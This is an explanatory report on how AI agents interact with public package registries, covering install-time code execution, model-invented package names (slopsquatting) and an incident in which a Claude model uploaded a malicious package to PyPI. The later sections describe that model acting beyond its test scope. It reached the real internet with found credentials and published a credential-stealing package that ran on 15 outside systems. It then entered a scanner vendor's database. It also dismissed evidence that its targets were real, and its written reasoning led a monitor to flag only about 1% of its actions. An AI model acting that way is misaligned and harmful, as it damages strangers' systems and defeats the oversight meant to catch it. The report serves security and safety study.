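# Packages that AI agents publish to public registries: detection, downstream installs and what cannot be undone

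## How package registries work

In 2026, AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and using online services, published code packages to the public registries from which programmers download software. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude uploaded one of these packages to PyPI, the Python registry, during a security test, and that the package ran on 15 real systems belonging to strangers in the about one hour before PyPI removed it.

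In May of the same year, more than 2,000 packages reached RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) traced them to OpenAI agents. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were involved, but RubyGems says it cannot tell who wrote the packages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*).

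The PyPI upload went through the same public procedure that a student uses to share a first library. Sharma (2026) writes in *Anthropic Incident* that the package was ordinary and that this is how packaging works. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells defences against malicious packages.

### Registries and packages

A registry is a public server from which people and programs download software by name. PyPI serves Python, npm serves JavaScript, RubyGems serves Ruby, and Docker Hub serves containers. RubyGems had handled more than 184 billion downloads when the security firm Trail of Bits described its 2024 review of the service in *Auditing the Ruby ecosystem's central package repository*.

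A registry holds packages, which are named, versioned bundles of code that a tool can download and install. Ruby programmers call them gems. PyPI's help page, *Common questions*, distinguishes between a "project" (the name and everything under it), a "release" (one version of the project) and a "file" (what a user downloads). One release may have several files because different operating systems need different builds.

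A typical program lists the packages it depends on, and those packages list their own dependencies. The install tool fetches all of them, so someone who requests one package may receive dozens from authors they have never heard of.

### One package from account to installation

To publish a Python library on PyPI, a developer first creates a free account. PyPI requires a verified email address before anyone can register a project or upload a file. It says this is so that it can reach maintainers and to make automated mass sign-ups harder. It also refuses passwords that appear in known data breaches and requires a second login factor, either a code from an authentication app or a hardware key. These checks confirm that the account holder controls an email address and a second factor, but not who the account holder is or whether it is a person.

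The developer then needs a credential for uploading, known generally as a publishing token. On PyPI this is usually an API token, a secret string that lets its holder upload packages in the name of the account. The developer can create a token that covers every project in the account or only one. The second factor protects the website login, but an upload needs only the token, so any program that can read the token can publish. PyPI revokes tokens that turn up on public websites. For automated builds, it recommends trusted publishing instead, which gives a build service the authority to publish without a stored token.

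The developer then packs the code into files and uploads them with a command-line tool. At this point PyPI runs checks, all of them automatic. It rejects a new project if its name matches a module in Python's standard library, is confusingly close to an existing project's name, already belongs to someone else, or is on a list of names that the administrators prohibit. That list includes "requirements.txt", because people who mistype a common install command would otherwise download whatever package had that name. PyPI also checks the file's size, whether its description displays properly, and whether anyone has used the same file name before. It never allows a file name to be reused, even after deletion, so that a given version of a project always leads to the same file.

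None of these checks involves a person judging what the code does. On most large registries, anyone with an account can publish a package, and it is available at once. The exceptions include CRAN (the archive for the statistical language R) and the Linux distribution Debian, where people look at a new package before admitting it.

Volume explains much of the difference. PyPI gained 130,000 new projects and 3.9 million new files in 2025, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, an online guide citing PyPI's annual review. That is more than 10,000 files a day. PyPI had one full-time security employee when its *Project Quarantine* appeared in 2024.

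Registries mostly search for malicious code after a package is published. RubyGems looks for suspicious gems already on the registry, and its systems detect 70–80% of the gems it removes, according to RubyGems' *Update on Malicious Gems Removal* (2025). That figure excludes malicious gems that nobody found, so it is not the detection rate for all malicious gems.

Once the package is public, copies spread. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Package index mirrors and caches* defines a mirror as a whole or partial copy of a registry that users can install from in place of the original. A cache keeps files that somebody has already downloaded so that they don't have to be fetched again. Companies also run proxies, which are private registries that pass a request on to the public one when they don't have the package. PyPI publishes a hash of every file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents,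 which users can check to confirm that a mirror's copy matches the original. A matching hash doesn't show that the file is safe, because an exact copy of a malicious file also matches.

PyPI's administrators do not control these copies. Since August 2025, their index has included a status for each project that installers and mirrors can read. PyPI (2025) hoped that others would act on this status, but it cannot require them to.

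A user installs a package by asking for it by name. The install tool, which for Python is usually pip, looks the name up in the index, picks a version that fits the request (normally the newest stable one) and does the same for each dependency. This step is called resolution. If no project has the name, the installation fails with an error. The tool matches only the text of the name, so if a stranger registered that name an hour ago, the installation succeeds even if the user had a different package in mind.

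Some tools can now refuse versions younger than a set age, a setting called a release delay. Nesbitt (2026) found in *Package Manager Trends* that between May and early September 2026, npm, Ruby's Bundler and several other tools added this setting, and Dependabot, a service that proposes dependency updates, made a three-day wait its default. Without a delay, strangers can download a package as soon as it is uploaded.

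### Why installing can mean executing

Installing a package can do more than copy files into a folder. Many packages contain install-time code, which runs during installation, before anyone uses the package.

In Python, whether installing a package runs its code depends on the format. A source distribution contains the code as its author wrote it, and the user's machine has to build it before installing it. The build instructions come from the package itself. In older projects they are in setup.py, an ordinary Python program that can do anything other programs can. It runs with the permissions of whoever started the installation, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains. On a developer's laptop, those permissions often include access to saved passwords and cloud credentials. According to Cisco Talos, a security research group, setup.py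 can run even when a package is only downloaded. This is expected behavior rather than a bug to be fixed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3721* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database about a different bug in pip, describes installing source distributions from an untrusted index as "already an unsafe operation".

The other Python format, the wheel, is already built, so pip only has to unpack it. A malicious wheel can still do harm, because its code runs when a program imports the package. Code can run even before the import if the wheel installs a .pth file, a small configuration file that Python processes every time it starts. According to the handbook, a malicious release of litellm, a library for calling language models, used a .pth file in March 2026 to send cloud credentials to an attacker's server.

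JavaScript has gone further than Python in restricting code that runs during installation. npm used to run scripts from every dependency automatically before, during and after installation. GitHub released npm v12 in July 2026 (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). Users of this version have to approve the packages whose scripts may run, and npm stores the approvals in a file that belongs to the project (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026). Older versions still run the scripts automatically, and v12 does not restrict code that runs when a package is imported. Ruby gems can include components written in C, which the install tool compiles by running a build script from the gem.

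The easiest way for an analyst to see what a package does is to install it, but installing it may be enough to trigger an attack.

### Container images, tags and digests

Docker Hub distributes container images, which bundle a program with the system files it needs so that it runs the same way on different machines. The code runs when someone starts a container from the image, not when they download it. People usually request an image by its tag, a name such as "latest" or "2.1". The publisher can point a tag at different contents at any time, so two people who request the same tag a week apart may get different software. People can also request an image by its digest, a hash that changes if anything in the image changes, and they then get exactly that image or an error. Moving a tag from a harmful image to a safe one therefore protects people who later request that tag. Anyone whose configuration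 names the harmful image's digest can still download it as long as the registry or a mirror still holds it.

### Yanking, quarantine and deletion

There are three ways to withdraw a package, and PyPI defines them as follows.

- To yank a release is to mark it as withdrawn: install tools skip it unless the user asks for that exact version and no other release fits.
- To quarantine a project or a single release is to make it impossible to install or change while administrators examine it, and they can restore it afterwards.
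- To delete a project, release or file is to remove it from the registry for good.

Yanking suits a release that is broken or has a security hole. PyPI's *Yanking* presents it as the non-destructive alternative to deletion, because projects that depend on the exact version yanked keep working. Those projects can also keep installing a malicious release, so yanking is a weak answer to malware. Install tools also differ in how they treat yanked releases, since the Python Enhancement Proposal that defines yanking allows tools to refuse them altogether but does not require this.

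Quarantine is the newest of the three, introduced by PyPI in 2024. Before then, administrators dealt with malicious projects mainly by removing them completely, which is hard to reverse if the report turns out to be mistaken. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Project Status Markers* now formally defines quarantine for any Python registry that adopts it. A quarantined project cannot receive new uploads, and its existing files cannot be downloaded. Other registries use these terms differently, especially "yank", and their deletion rules also vary.

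### Side effects, and three ways an agent can be involved

A side effect is a change that an agent makes outside its task. If a developer tells an agent to fix a bug and the agent also opens a PyPI account, the account is a side effect. If a release bot publishes a new version every Friday, the new version is not a side effect, because publishing is the bot's task. Loosely worded tasks are harder to judge because they set a goal without limiting how to reach it, so people can reasonably disagree about which changes were outside the task.

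A side effect is irreversible when neither the agent nor its operator, the person or company running it, can restore the earlier state. Read strictly, this definition covers almost every upload to PyPI, because PyPI never allows a file name to be reused, even after the owner deletes the file. Losing a file name is trivial, but the harm is much more serious if the code has run on other people's machines. Nothing done at the registry can undo that, and a password that the code sent elsewhere stays exposed until its owner changes it. Reversibility also depends on who controls the account. An operator who cannot log in to an account that the agent created has to ask the registry's administrators to take the package down.

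An agent can come into contact with a registry in three roles, and the risks are quite different.

An AI agent can suggest a package name that does not exist. The suggestion changes nothing on the registry, and it leads to harm only if somebody else registers the name and a user then installs the package.

An AI agent can install a package like any other user. Code that runs during installation has the same access as the agent, which for a coding agent may include a company's source code and publishing tokens.

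An AI agent can also publish a package. To do so, it needs an account and a credential, and strangers can then download the package from the public registry. Both of the 2026 incidents involved publishing.

One agent can fill more than one role. When a coding assistant both picks a package name and runs the install command, no person has a chance to notice before the install that the package is less than a week old.

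## Package names that models invent

A language model invents a package name when it suggests a package that does not exist. Most researchers call this package hallucination. Whoever registers the name first controls the code that anyone who later follows the model's suggestion will run.

Attackers' registration of package names that models invent has been called "slopsquatting" since April 2025. Nesbitt (2025) recalls that Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested the word when the two were discussing failed install requests. It is based on "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspellings of popular names. Nesbitt posted the word on Mastodon and it caught on. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, had documented the attack in 2023.

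### Why the names sound right

A language model writes by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from patterns in its training text. It produces package names the same way, and unless it has a search tool, it has no list of packages to consult. Package names follow loose conventions, such as the name of a framework, a hyphen and the job the package does, so an invented name built from familiar parts can be about as probable as a real one, especially if the real one was rare in the training text.

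Park's *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report from the security company Trend Micro, examined models' answers to 100 web-programming tasks. Most answers contained no invented package names. The invented names clustered in tasks that called for several new libraries at once, and they typically combined word parts that appear together in real names.

Some of the package names that models invent are the names of real modules. The JavaScript framework Ember, for example, has modules with names such as @ember/service. Programmers write that name in their code, but Ember ships the module inside its main package, so there is no package with that name to install. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found four such Ember names among those that all five tested models invented. Churilov suggests that tutorials which refer to a package by a module's name or an informal name lead different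 companies' models to the same mistake.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested other explanations for 76,489 invented Python names. Confusion between languages explained some of them, since 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages. Only 133 were the names of packages that had disappeared from PyPI. Only 13.4% were within two characters of a real name and nearly half were six or more characters away, so most were new compositions rather than misspellings.

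Models usually pick each token with some randomness, and more randomness produces more invented names, but it is not the main cause. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 19.3% of the Python packages its models suggested did not exist even when they always picked the most probable token, compared with 24.7% at ordinary settings.

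### How researchers count them

The usual measure is a simple ratio:

rate = invented names suggested ÷ all package names suggested

To find invented package names, researchers have a model write code for thousands of prompts, then extract the package names and compare them with the registry's full list. They count a name fifty times if the model suggests it fifty times.

Extracting package names from generated code is awkward because Python code names modules rather than packages. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) gives the example of "import cv2", a correct line that imports a module from the package opencv-python. A study that treats cv2 as a package name will wrongly count it as invented. Standard-library modules, which come with Python and need no package, cause the same problem. Without a correction for these modules, the 24.7% figure in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against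 Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* would have been 32.3%.

Comparing package names with the registry can undercount invented ones. If someone registers an invented name before the researchers copy the registry's list, the name counts as real. The measured rate therefore falls as attackers register more of these names, even though the danger rises. Spracklen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound for this reason.

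### The 2024 baseline

Most later work still cites their study. It appeared at USENIX Security in 2025, but the tests date from early 2024. The researchers gave 16 models about 19,200 prompts per language. Half were Stack Overflow questions, and half were tasks that another model had written from the descriptions of popular packages. Fourteen models answered in both Python and JavaScript and two in Python only, which gave 576,000 code samples.

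The researchers then collected names in three ways:

- They searched the output for install commands, which turned up in 7% of it.
- They showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed.
- They gave each model the original task again and asked which packages would help.

This produced 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were invented. Many of the invented names were repeats, leaving 205,474 distinct ones. The 19.7% is a share of names, not of code samples.

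The average rate of invented package names was 21.7% for open models and 5.2% for the commercial models, which were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. An earlier, smaller test by Lanyado found rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, while Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.76% and 4.05%. Such large differences between two tests of the same models are a good reason to distrust comparisons across methods.

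An attacker gains little from a name that a model produces only once, so the researchers also tested repetition. They took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times on four of the models. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Of the distinct invented names, 81% appeared in only one model's output.

### Five models in 2026

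Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package names.

| Model | Invented names, both languages | Python | JavaScript | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
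| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini comes last in one column and first in another because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and answers without code contain no packages, real or invented.

These figures come from the paper's fourth version, published in November 2026. Earlier versions gave 4.62% to 6.10%, and those numbers still circulate. Those versions used package lists from 2025, so they counted packages that had appeared since then as inventions. They also made the cv2 mistake, and 189 of the 1,394 supposed inventions for Claude Haiku 4.5 were correct import statements. For the new version, Churilov checked each remaining name against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. The rates fell by about a fifth.

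The two studies used the same prompts and calculated the same ratio, but they collected package names differently. Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked models for lists of packages, and they rejected reading import statements as inaccurate. Churilov read install commands and import statements and asked the models nothing further. Judging by the papers' totals, the 2024 study collected about 3.9 names per code sample and the 2026 study about 0.7. Churilov treats the results as one series and places the 2026 models level with the best commercial models of 2024. However, a model that has to supply a list has more chances to produce an obscure name, so Churilov's method might well have given lower rates in 2024 too.

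One of the comparisons also uses rates for different sets of programming languages. Churilov compares Claude Haiku 4.5's 3.63% with GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, the best result of 2024. The older paper's appendix lists 3.59% as GPT-4 Turbo's rate for Python alone, and Haiku's Python rate is 4.38%.

The drop among open models, from an average of 21.7% in the 2024 study to 4.80% for DeepSeek V3.2, also doesn't show that open models in general have improved. The 2024 study mostly tested small models, several with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and DeepSeek V3.2 is far larger. Small models still invent names at about the old rate. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* reported an average of 24.7% in August 2026 across eight models, including ones with 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters.

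JavaScript also had a higher rate than Python in 2024 (21.3% against 15.8%), but in 2026 Python's rate was higher for every model. Churilov suspects that Python's less uniform naming is the cause. The method may also have contributed to Python's higher rate, since mismatches between module and package names are mainly a Python problem. Churilov removed the mismatches that appear in a list of about 1,157 common import names, but rarer ones still count as inventions.

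In April 2026, leading models from several companies were still inventing a few percent of the package names they suggested.

### Prompts and shared names

How often a model invents package names depends heavily on the prompt, so a headline rate reflects the prompts tested as much as the model. In Churilov's data, Stack Overflow questions gave rates of 2.3% to 3.1% across all models, and model-written tasks gave 4.8% to 5.4%. Raj and Sahu found a much wider spread when they tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Routine requests gave rates of 0 to 10%, and prompts designed to provoke inventions gave 40 to 73%.

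For an attacker, the number of people who receive the same wrong name matters more than the average. In the 2026 replication, all five models invented the same 104 names (88 for PyPI and 16 for npm), an overlap that the older study did not report. Earlier versions of the paper counted 127. The 104 names were under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but the models repeated them so often that they made up about 42% of all inventions. One package under such a name could reach users of four AI companies.

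Just over half of the shared names differ from a real package's name by a single character, whereas most of the names from 2024 were very different from any real package's name.

Invented names may be less concentrated in real use than this. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined code from users' actual conversations with chatbots and found no invented module name that occurred 50 or more times. It concluded that newer models mostly make one-off mistakes. This does not contradict the list of 104, because the study counted modules rather than packages and its conversations were more varied than a fixed set of prompts. But it suggests that a typical invented name would attract few visitors.

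### Agents that can look a name up

An agent with a search tool can check a package name before using it, and in all the available tests, access to outside information lowered the rate of invented names.

Park tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and the programming editor Cursor with added tools for documentation and web search. The two agents invented about half as many package names as the models had on their own. Cursor invented even fewer, but it still made one up occasionally, sometimes by carrying over a name from JavaScript to Python.

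Park ran the experiment by hand on only ten tasks, chosen because the plain models had invented the most names on them. This choice favors the agents, because tasks picked for unusually bad results tend to look better on a second run whatever the tool, so some of the improvement may be luck. The added tools supplied documentation, step-by-step planning and web pages, a weaker safeguard than checking whether a package exists on PyPI. The replication did not test agents, on the grounds that retrieval could eliminate invented names.

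Tests without agents support the same conclusion. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up material related to the request and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* found that this cut the average hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues tried it with short statements about real packages. One CodeLlama model's rate fell from 26.3% to 13.4%, and a DeepSeek model's fell less, from 16.1% to 12.2%.

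Further training on answers without invented names had a bigger effect, lowering the DeepSeek model's rate of invented names to 2.7%. But the share of standard programming problems that the model solved on the first attempt also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) instead monitors package names as the model writes them, and aims for a rate of zero.

Software can reduce the rate of invented package names, as researchers define it, to zero by rejecting every name that the registry does not list. But an invented name passes this check once an attacker has registered it. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, call this "The Illusion of Verification". They add that an attacker can supply documentation and a convincing code repository, so even a person who looks further may see nothing wrong.

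Training that uses the registry to label names as good or bad has the same weakness, because an attacker who registers an invented name changes its label from bad to good.

A useful check therefore has to cover more than whether the name exists. Raj and Sahu follow the existence check with a classifier, a small model that assesses the package using ten features of its name and PyPI record. Their pipeline produced code without invented names in 76% of runs over 300 prompts. A release delay also helps against newly registered names, but not against those an attacker registered long before.

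### When somebody registers the name

The best-known case is older than the word slopsquatting. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a command-line program called huggingface-cli, which users install through a package named huggingface_hub. Lanyado noticed that models kept telling users to install a package called "huggingface-cli", which did not exist, and published a harmless one under that name.

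Willison (2024) reports that Lanyado's package had 30,000 downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024 and cautions that it is unclear whether generated code led to them. Mirrors and security scanners also download new packages, so neither number measures how many people a model misled. There is firmer evidence that people had begun to use the name. According to a 2024 report by The Register, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, a project of the Chinese company Alibaba, included installing Lanyado's package.

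The react-codeshift case, from January 2026, involves agents directly. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes searching public code for commands that use npx, which downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. The search found react-codeshift, a name nobody had registered. The invented name looks like a blend of jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real packages that do similar work.

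Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, traced the package name react-codeshift to a single change in October 2025, when somebody added 47 AI-written skill files to a public repository. Skill files are text instructions that coding agents load for a particular kind of task. At least two of these files told the agent to run react-codeshift. Other people copied the repository, including one who copied it into more than 30 of their own projects, and somebody translated the files into Japanese. The name appeared in 237 repositories by 14 January, when Eriksen registered it with an empty package.

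The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for automatic copying and scanning, and then one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the skill files. That is plausible, since unused packages usually drop to zero after the first day, but download figures do not show whether an agent or a person ran the command.

Studies that measure how often models invent package names would miss most of this case, because a model need only have invented the name once before it spread by copying. An agent that read the file was following written instructions, so even a model that never invents names could have run the same command. The package that Claude uploaded to PyPI in 2026 also goes back to a document, in which a fictional company's setup instructions named a package that did not exist.

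Neither of these registrations did any harm, because a researcher registered the names first. An apparent large-scale malicious case came in August 2026, when more than 700 malicious packages reached npm within 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* calls this slopsquatting in its title, but its text adds that the names may be "randomly generated". The Hacker News (2026) quoted that sentence from OpenSourceMalware's researcher Paul McCarty.

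The slopsquatting label needs evidence that models suggest these names in answer to ordinary requests, ideally in answers that predate the packages. OpenSourceMalware presents no such test. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes the same campaign without using the word slopsquatting and explains the names more simply. The attacker combined a few fixed terms, such as "bigops" and "bnpl", with other words, and appears to have automated creating the accounts and packages.

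Names built from such a template can resemble the ones models invent, since both kinds combine familiar parts. They might equally suit dependency confusion, an attack Nesbitt explains, in which someone publishes a public package under the name of a company's private one and a badly configured install tool fetches the public version. None of the reports establishes which names, if any, a model had suggested, so the campaign is not evidence of how often slopsquatting happens.

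The sizes in these reports differ less than they seem to. OpenSourceMalware tracked 788 packages and Sonatype 846 "components". Socket's *Flooding Dropper* lists 789 distinct packages and a total of 865, so the higher figures probably count some packages more than once.

Churilov checked more systematically whether anyone takes up invented names. Of the 2,282 names that the five models invented in April 2026, 25 (about 1%) had an owner by 7 November. One package had carried malware, which npm removed. Another was empty, and its publisher described it as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others.

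The list of names that all five models invented became public by mistake on 30 April, a day after Churilov sent it privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company. This made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. Over the next six months, one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others were registered, about 1% of each group. The test could have detected only a large effect, a rise from 1% to about 10%, so it is weak evidence that publishing the names is safe.

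The 1% is not the rate of slopsquatting either, because the study had no comparison group of plausible names that no model had suggested, and someone might have registered some of the 25 anyway. Many of the shared names are one character away from a real package, so they would also interest an ordinary typosquatter. Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had once removed malware. Those packages may have had nothing to do with AI when they appeared, but a model that still suggests their names gives an attacker a reason to try them again.

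### Reserving names

A registry can also make a name unavailable before an attacker tries to register it. PyPI does this with a list of prohibited names and its similarity rule. On npm, a name such as @ember/service begins with a scope, a prefix that belongs to one organisation and that outsiders cannot publish under. npm also leaves its own placeholder under some names after removing malware from them.

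These rules already cover part of the problem. PyPI's security team told Churilov that an outsider could still register 41 of the Python names on the original list, fewer than half. Socket found that 12 of the 18 npm names were also available. Earlier versions of the paper reported the total of 53, but the Python part of the list has since changed, and Churilov gives no new total. The 12 npm names remain on the corrected list.

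Nobody could reserve every name that a model might invent. In the 2024 study alone, models invented more than 200,000, and most came from a single model. A smaller effort looks worthwhile, because blocking the 104 shared names in the newer test would have covered about two fifths of its inventions. The list would need regular updates as models change, and honest developers could no longer use the blocked names.

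Outsiders can reserve names too, as Eriksen did with react-codeshift. Spracklen and colleagues chose not to publish even empty packages under invented names, because they thought it would mislead users, waste the registry's resources and perhaps break its terms of service. An outsider's placeholder also leaves users dependent on whoever controls the account.

If the registry prohibits a name, the install command fails and the agent learns that the package does not exist. But a placeholder installs without an error, and the mistake shows up only when the program tries to use code that is not there.

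## A Claude model publishes a package to PyPI

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a package to PyPI in July 2026 during a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which the player must break into a machine and find hidden data, the flag. AI companies use these exercises to measure how well a model could carry out a cyberattack. Irregular, a company that builds test environments, had supplied this one to Anthropic. The model was running without the filters that block hacking requests in Anthropic's public products.

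### From the task to the upload

Anthropic prompted Claude to attack a fictional company, told it that the environment was a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But machines in the exercise were connected to the real internet, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic says neither company knew this until Anthropic reviewed its records in late July.

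Anthropic's longer assessment, published in September, numbers Claude's actions (the commands and requests it sent) from 0 to 1,881. At about action 30, Claude used credentials it had found inside the exercise and reached the real internet.

Claude also found what looked like a made-up company's setup instructions for new developers. They included a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI, and one of the simulated users was supposed to install it periodically. By action 69, Claude planned to register the name, put code in the package that collected the target's credentials, and wait for the simulated user to install it.

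This package's name came from the exercise, whereas the names used in slopsquatting come from models. Anthropic considers it plausible that the designers meant players to solve the exercise this way, but is unsure.

Publishing the package took most of the session. PyPI requires an email address, and the email providers that Claude tried first wanted a phone number. Claude looked for a free phone number service without success. It then tried to get money for a paid one, including by using credentials for online payment services and searching for cryptocurrency, but that failed too. Eventually it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package between actions 1395 and 1450.

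Fifteen systems outside the test downloaded the package and ran its code. Anthropic's July post described only one of them, a security company's malware scanner. By September, Anthropic believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to see what the packages do.

When one of these scanners installed the package, Claude's code sent the scanner's access credentials to a collection point that Claude had set up. Claude then used them to enter the scanner vendor's live database. Claude had not targeted the vendor and did not know it existed when it uploaded the package. Anthropic has not named the vendor. Sharma writes that it was not StepSecurity and that Anthropic confirmed this in writing.

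PyPI withdrew the package, but by then Claude had the credentials. It was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

### What Claude wrote about the risk

Mythos 5 writes out its reasoning before it acts, and Anthropic published a lightly redacted transcript of the run on 9 September. It is 1,022 pages long, according to the journalist Hakan (2026) in *Edition 14* of the newsletter *readwrite*.

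Claude considered whether PyPI was real long before it had an account there. At action 81 it met bot protection on the registration page and wrote that it "smells like the REAL internet." It next reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then concluded, with fair confidence, that the internet it could see was a simulation.

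It relied partly on the certificate authorities behind its connections, which are organizations that vouch for the identity of websites. A test environment that imitates the internet may have to supply fake ones. Claude did not recognize the authorities it saw and mistook them for fakes.

Claude also treated the 2026 date on the systems as proof that somebody had staged the environment. The real internet in July 2026 would show the same date, so it was not evidence of staging. A model's training text stops at some point, and Claude probably mistook that point for the present. In one of Anthropic's later simulations, a Claude model argued that the real year was 2025.

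After that, Claude interpreted each new sign of a real internet as part of the simulation. It guessed that a payment service might have a button for faking payments, because simulations often include one. When security scanners began to install its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

It is harder to tell whether Claude believed what it wrote, because models do not write down everything that affects their choices. Anthropic tried to find out by experimenting with the transcript.

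In one experiment, fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw the result of each action without the history of the run. They judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Claude had clearly recognized such evidence only three times, about 1% of all actions. It had described the results as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and ignored the question in 27%. So the model was able to recognize the real internet, but something about the run led it to treat the results as simulated.

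The researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked Claude whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Claude committed to the upload, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time Claude published the package. It should have risen, because Claude had gathered more evidence over that period that the internet was real.

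Claude's answers also depended on who it expected to read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions and 27% of the time when the researchers described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in 7%. In one exchange, Claude put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called this estimate "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

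Clearer signs that the connection was real did not make Claude less likely to act outside the test. The researchers went back to action 67, where Claude was about to commit to its plan, added such signs and let the model continue. The share of reruns in which Claude wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test in about 45% of reruns, the same as without the new evidence. Claude often did not go ahead within the five turns the researchers sampled, so the upload was not certain even at that point.

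Two changes did have a large effect. One was a line in a tool's output identifying the host as live on the public internet and not a copy. With that line, Claude never uploaded the package by the planned route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. The other was a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction.

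Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Claude referred to a simulated environment in 234 actions, and in 44 of these the tools produced a description of something real. This suggests that Claude may have had doubts it did not write down, but the tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Other language models graded most of the answers in all these experiments, so the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the individual percentages.

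Claude's written reasoning was persuasive enough to mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, also based on a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the full transcript. When Anthropic removed Claude's reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

### Which package it was

Neither Anthropic's July post nor its September assessment names the package, and the July post does not date the upload. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed only that the earliest of its incidents went back to April, which left outsiders with about four months of PyPI uploads to search.

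Aikido, the security company where Eriksen works, suggested that the package was anthropickit. Corgea, another security company, also connected anthropickit to Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropickit was malicious, since it stole login keys and other secrets during installation. But OSV's *MAL-2026-5755* assigns it to a separate campaign from June 2026 and describes it as aimed at developers looking for Anthropic-related tools. Such a name would be more useful to an ordinary thief than in a test about a fictional company. Corgea lists only one version of anthropickit, whereas Claude published three versions of its package.

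The right answer came from someone called Boyd, in a chat group that looks for traces of AI agents on the open web. On 6 September, Boyd posted a document, apparently about a month old, that pointed to a package called mlflow-ui. Hakan checked this against public download data and PyPI's change log, and the dates and the small number of downloads fitted.

OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), the public advisory for mlflow-ui, supports the identification. It lists three versions and attributes the package to an Anthropic agent in a misconfigured test environment. OSV last changed the entry on 9 September, the day Anthropic released the transcript. Together, these records make it unlikely that the package was anthropickit.

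The name mlflow-ui made the upload riskier than an obscure name would have, because a real developer could have mistaken the package for part of MLflow, a popular machine-learning project. MLflow's own package had 778,243 downloads on the same day, according to Hakan. The uploaded package also carried MLflow's name and homepage, according to the advisory.

### How long it was available, and who stopped it

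Anthropic has given three figures for how long the package was available. On 30 July it reported roughly one hour. On 9 September it reported about 90 minutes, and the next day it corrected this to less than an hour.

PyPI's change log is more precise, dating the creation of mlflow-ui to 11:27 UTC on 18 July. Hakan reports that PyPI quarantined the project within 18 minutes. The OSV advisory gives its publication time as 11:43 UTC, 16 minutes after the project appeared, so defenders had evidently noticed the project by then.

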